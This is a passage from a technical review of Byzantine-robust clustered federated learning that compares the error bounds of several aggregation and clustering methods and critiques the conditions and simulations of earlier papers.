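A better algorithm could not remove the shared floor either. Suppose 170 machines appear to be of one kind and 30 of the other. If the ten attackers are among the 30, the small cluster makes up 20 of the 190 honest machines, or 10.5%. If they are among the 170, it makes up 30 of 190, or 15.8%. The server cannot distinguish these two cases, and their best shared models are 0.053 apart, so any algorithm is wrong by at least 0.026 in one of them, however much data the machines hold.

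With one shared model, an attacker can do harm just by copying an honest machine's gradient, because the copy changes the weight of each kind of data in the average. If each cluster has its own model, copying a member of the cluster does that model no harm, because the copied gradient points towards the right target. To do damage, attackers then have to deviate within the scatter of honest gradients, which shrinks like 1/√n.

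A shared model is still better when the clusters are close together. With 100 data points per machine in this example, a machine in the small cluster has an error of about 0.1 working alone, and the shared model has a smaller error if the clusters are less than about 0.08 apart. Reliable clustering needs a separation of about 0.4. Between 0.08 and 0.4, machines in the small cluster may do best working alone.

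The shared model's guarantee also holds when attackers outnumber a cluster. If the small cluster had only eight machines, no algorithm could guarantee it an accurate model of its own, but the shared model would still be within about 0.05 of w⋆. This would be of little use to the eight machines, because w⋆ would be 0.96 from the model they need.

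## The bounds on one scale, and what simulations show

The floors in the seven cases so far are in different units, and the share of attackers is calculated from different totals. Floors that look alike can therefore differ by a large factor, so comparing them requires converting the units and attacker shares first.

### Putting the floors in the same units

Some papers bound the distance r to the best model, and others bound the loss gap or the length of the gradient. For a λ-strongly convex and L-smooth loss,

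(λ/2)r² ≤ F(w) − F(w⋆) ≤ (L/2)r² and λr ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ Lr.

A loss gap g thus implies a distance of at most √(2g/λ), and a gradient of length h implies a distance of at most h/λ. Converting only once is best because each conversion is based on the worst direction. With λ = 1 and L = 4, a distance of 0.05 implies a loss gap of at most 0.005, and converting that gap back gives a distance of at most 0.1, twice the original.

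The square root also changes how a floor depends on α. The shared model's floor on the loss gap is proportional to α, but as a distance it is proportional to √α, which shrinks more slowly than the median's α/√n as α falls.

Some bounds hold with high probability, while Werner and colleagues bound the expected squared distance. By Markov's inequality, a squared distance exceeds 20 times its expectation with probability at most 5%. Converting their bound into one that holds with 95% probability can therefore multiply the bound on the distance by √20, or about 4.5.

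The papers also measure the attackers' fraction differently. In the example with 200 machines, ten of them attackers, and honest clusters of 120, 50 and 20, the overall fraction α is 0.05. For an attack on the smallest cluster, the ratio α/p is 0.5 and the attackers' share of the cluster is 1/3. Ghosh and colleagues use the share, while Tao and colleagues use four times the ratio, which is 2 here.

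The noise level σ also has two meanings. Zhu and colleagues bound the variance in each direction, while Werner and colleagues sum it over all d coordinates, which makes their σ up to √d times as large. For averages of 100 points with unit variance per coordinate, Werner and colleagues' σ is 0.1 with one parameter and 1 with 100 parameters. The separation they require for a cluster with a tenth of the machines then rises from about 1 to about 10.

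The factors hidden in the O-notation can be larger than any of these conversions. Tao and colleagues restate the trimmed-mean bound of Yin and colleagues with its constants. For a group of M machines with N honest data points, the aggregation error is at most

(vd/ε)·(3√2·β/√n + 2/√(nM))·√(log(1 + NL̂D) + (log M)/d),

plus smaller terms. For the smallest cluster in the example, with all ten attackers in it, β = 1/3, ε = 1/6, d = v = 1 and L̂D = 5, this gives 3.8. With all constants set to one, the floor was 0.056. The worst attack on the trimmed mean sends enormous values, so that the server averages the ten largest of the 20 honest numbers, and that causes an error of only about 0.08. The guarantee is therefore about fifty times weaker than the rule's real performance, and the version without constants is slightly too optimistic.

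### The seven cases side by side

The next table gives every floor as a distance for a one-parameter model with λ = σ = 1, where σ is the standard deviation of the gradient at one data point. It omits constants and logarithms. M_j is the number of honest machines in cluster j, and α_j = α/(α + p_j) is the attackers' share of that cluster if they all join it.

| Case | Floor | Attacker fraction must be below | Main assumptions | What the algorithm must be told |
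|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group, median or trimmed mean | α/√n + 1/√(nm), and for the median also 1/n | 1/2 | Bounded skewness (median) or sub-exponential gradients (trimmed mean) | A bound on α for the trimmed mean |
| One group, filtering | √(α/n) + 1/√(nm) | 1/2 | Bounded variance in every direction | α and σ |
| Clusters, grouped once by edge cutting | α_j/√n + 1/√(nM_j) | p | Enough data for the separation, and strong convexity at every data point | A linking threshold and a bound on α_j |
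| Clusters, regrouped every round by loss | α/(p√n) + 1/√(pmn), and for the median also 1/n | p/8 | Good starting models and fresh data in every round | k, and a bound on α/p for the trimmed mean |
| Clusters, grouped by gradient distance | √(1/(nM_j) + 1/(p_jΔn^1.5) + αΔ/√n) | An unspecified constant times p | Separation of at least 1/(p√n), and the same best model throughout a cluster | σ, Δ and p_j, to set the radius |
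| List of models (mean estimation only) | √(log(1 + α/p_j)/n) | No fixed limit | Gaussian data and very many machines | A lower bound on p_j |
| One shared model | G√(α/(1 − (2 + B²)α)) | 1/(2 + B²) | (G,B)-heterogeneity | A bound on the number of attackers |

*EBS-CFL* has no row because its bound does not contain the attacker fraction.

The floors in different rows apply to different problems. The shared model's floor measures the distance from a compromise between the clusters, and the filtering floor covers heavy-tailed gradients, for which the median's α/√n term is not available. The rows for clusters are the most comparable, since their floors all bound the distance from a cluster's own best model.

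For the 200-machine example, suppose each machine has 100 points and the best models for the clusters of 120, 50 and 20 machines are 0, 1 and 2. These numbers give the following values for the smallest cluster, again without constants.

| Method | Value | Do the proved conditions hold with ten attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| Edge cutting | 0.056 | Yes, if the gradient bound G, λ and L all equal one (the separation must exceed about 0.92) |
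| Trimmed K-means, a tenth of honest machines misplaced | 0.062 | No, about 47,000 honest machines would be necessary |
| Regrouping every round | 0.072 | No, the limit is two attackers |
| Gradient distance | 0.12 | Only if the unspecified constant allows α = p/2 |
| Filtering, with the clusters known | 0.076 | Yes |
| List of models | 0.064 | Unclear, since the required number of machines is an unspecified polynomial |
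| One shared model | 0.16 from the shared target, 1.5 from the cluster's own | Yes |

The small differences between the floors in the table mean little. Even when the clusters are known, ten attackers can force an error of 0.067 on 20 honest machines with Gaussian data, before any sampling noise. No method can beat this lower bound on such data, yet three values in the table are below it, including edge cutting's 0.056. The omitted constants are therefore larger than the gaps between most of the rows, so the conditions separate the methods much better than the floors do.

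### The claim that iterating beats clustering first

Tao and colleagues say that their iterative algorithm has a better error rate than the three-stage algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, but they compare it only with the version that uses trimmed K-means. The two rates are equal for two clusters with opposite centres, because trimmed K-means then puts no honest machine in the wrong cluster. They argue that for many clusters or parameters, trimmed K-means leaves mistakes that the third stage never corrects.

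They later summarise the disadvantage as an extra term of order d²/(p²√n), which their comparison does not derive. A similar term does follow from the theorem on trimmed K-means. The misclustered fraction there includes

σ²(1 + kd/N)/(Δ²γ),

where σ is the scatter of the local minimisers, N the number of honest machines and γ the smallest cluster's fraction of them. Multiplying this by d/√n gives, for equal clusters and large d, a term of order d²/(p²√n) times σ²/(Δ²m). The extra factor is tiny when the minimisers are accurate. In one of the settings that Tao and colleagues simulated, with ten clusters, 400 machines and 50 parameters, it is about 0.00001.

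Tao and colleagues also object that the theorem on trimmed K-means needs sub-Gaussian minimisers, which excludes estimating the mean of a Poisson distribution. The objection is correct but matters little in practice once each machine averages many points. If the mean is 5 and each machine averages n = 100 points, an average five standard deviations too high is only two to three times as likely as under a Gaussian.

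When n is large enough, the edge-cutting version, which Tao and colleagues leave out, matches the oracle that knows the clusters. Its bound is never worse than theirs in its dependence on α, p, n and m, since α/(α + p_j) is smaller than α/p. It is clearly better in the large clusters, because the iterative bound uses the smallest cluster's p for every cluster. In the example, the largest cluster's floor is 0.017 with edge cutting and 0.072 with the iterative formula. Edge cutting also needs no starting models, and its theorem allows attackers to make up almost half of a cluster.

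The claim holds when each machine has few data points relative to the number of parameters. Edge cutting needs n to grow with G², which can be proportional to d. The iterative method's condition on n depends instead on how much the loss varies across data points. In linear regression, that variation depends on the distance between models, not directly on d. The advantage still requires good starting models, few attackers in the smallest cluster and enough data for the regrouping.

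### The simulations of Tao and colleagues

Tao and colleagues tested linear regression with noise of variance 0.2 and 100 points per machine. Each cluster's true coefficients were a random vector of zeros and ones, scaled to length one. The experiments used two, five, ten and fifteen equal-sized clusters on 80 to 600 machines, with 20 to 500 parameters and 50 trials per setting. Attackers made up 5% of the machines, and the trimming level was also 5%. They compared four algorithms: the iterative method with the median, the same method with the trimmed mean, IFCA with plain averages, and the three-stage algorithm with trimmed K-means.

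With five and ten clusters, the three-stage algorithm was the most accurate at 20 and 50 parameters and the least accurate at high dimension. IFCA was generally worse than the robust iterative methods. All of them became less accurate as the number of clusters grew.

Tao and colleagues attribute the three-stage algorithm's failure to trimmed K-means, but its first stage probably fails as well. With d parameters and n data points, a machine's least-squares fit has an expected squared error of 0.2·d/(n − d − 1). At 100 points per machine, that is a distance of about 0.22 for 20 parameters and 0.45 for 50, while the clusters are typically 1 apart. At 100 parameters the expected squared error is infinite, and with more than 100, infinitely many models fit a machine's data perfectly, so no clustering rule can do much with the results. A regularised fit in the first stage might have given a fairer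 comparison.

Comparing losses avoids this problem. The expected loss is 0.2 at a machine's true model and about 1.2 at another cluster's, whatever the number of parameters. With 100 points, a machine measures each loss to within about 14%, so it can easily tell the two losses apart once the models are close to their targets. The simulations support the claim of Tao and colleagues in the regime where theory also supports it. They don't test edge cutting, which could probably have grouped the machines at 20 and 50 parameters.

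### The simulated settings do not meet the theorem's conditions

The trimmed-mean theorem requires that 4α/p plus a term for misplaced machines be at most β, and that β be below one half. These experiments use p = 0.95/k and β = 0.05.

| Clusters | Machines | Attackers | 4α/p | Attackers' share if all join one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 0.42 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 1.05 | 21% |
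| 10 | 400 | 20 | 2.1 | 34% |
| 15 | 600 | 30 | 3.2 | 44% |

The condition fails in every row. With five or more clusters, no valid trimming level could satisfy it. With two clusters, β could be raised above 0.42, but the term for misplaced machines would then be at least 4.3 for a failure probability of 5%, so each machine would need more than fifty times as much data. The median's condition fails too, because with five or more clusters p/4 − α is negative, and the condition requires the square root of a fraction with that denominator. The theorems also assume fresh data in each round, but 300 rounds would divide a machine's 100 points into 600 portions.

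The good results under these conditions show that the algorithm works well even where its guarantee does not apply, at least against attackers of this kind, but they do not confirm the rate. Tao and colleagues read the growth of the error with k as evidence for the dependence on p, but every setting has 38 honest machines per cluster, so the sampling term 1/√(pmn) is always the same. The attackers do not gather in one cluster either, so their average share stays near 5%. The error probably grows with k because finding more models creates more chances for poor starts and wrong groupings.

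The attackers are also mild. Each one has data generated from coefficients of length 3 and sends the gradient at three times the current model. If a fraction a of a group does this, ignoring sampling noise, plain averaging settles at a distance of

a·‖3w⋆ − b‖/(1 + 2a)

from the best model w⋆, where b is the average of the attackers' coefficients. Two attackers among 40 machines shift the model by about 0.12. For comparison, a least-squares fit to all the honest data of one cluster has an error of about 0.17 at 500 parameters, so at that size sampling noise can hide much of the attack.

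The error measure in these simulations, the average over clusters, would also hide a concentrated attack. If all 20 attackers joined one of the ten clusters and sent the same kind of message, that cluster's error under plain averaging would rise to about 0.44. The average error from this attack would be only 0.044, less than the 0.12 when the attackers spread out evenly.

Coordinated attackers could do more damage. If all 20 join one cluster and send extreme values, they can shift the median in every coordinate by about 0.72 standard deviations of an honest machine's gradient. With 500 parameters, this moves the model by at least 0.7, and the clusters are only about 1 apart.

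### Simulations with uneven clusters or coordinated attackers

The mixture experiments of Dmitriev and colleagues come closest to the worst case, because the attackers place false clusters near the smallest group and the reported error is the worst group's. But with 12% outliers and a smallest group of 2%, α/p is 6, far above the limit up to which the floor α/(p√n) applies. Because the task is mean estimation, the experiments also don't show how errors build up when machines regroup during training.

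*Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization (2024)* studies coordinated attackers. Each cluster has 35 honest machines with 500 images each and 15 attackers with 1,200 each, so the attackers hold 51% of the training images. They know the clusters and one another, favour each other's models, and relabel pictures of the letter O as zeros. This attack is more capable than the one Tao and colleagues test, but attackers make up 30% of the machines in every cluster. With three such clusters, the 45 attackers could instead have joined one cluster and outnumbered its 35 honest machines.

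Werner and colleagues tested their assumptions by simulating four clusters of 75 machines, giving the algorithm the correct grouping, and tracking how much gradients differed within and between clusters. Differences within a cluster stayed bounded relative to the cluster's average gradient, and gradients from different clusters stayed apart, as the theorem requires. But the simulated labels contain no noise, so every machine's gradient is zero at its cluster's best model. With noisy labels, the average gradient would reach zero at a point where the individual gradients do not, and the ratio of within-cluster differences to the average gradient would grow without limit near that point.

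A direct test of the smallest-cluster floor would keep the total number of attackers fixed, send all of them to one cluster, and shrink that cluster from run to run. It would report the distance from the best model separately for each cluster. For one parameter and Gaussian data, the exact formula for the median already predicts the result, so the test could also show how much regrouping adds to the error.
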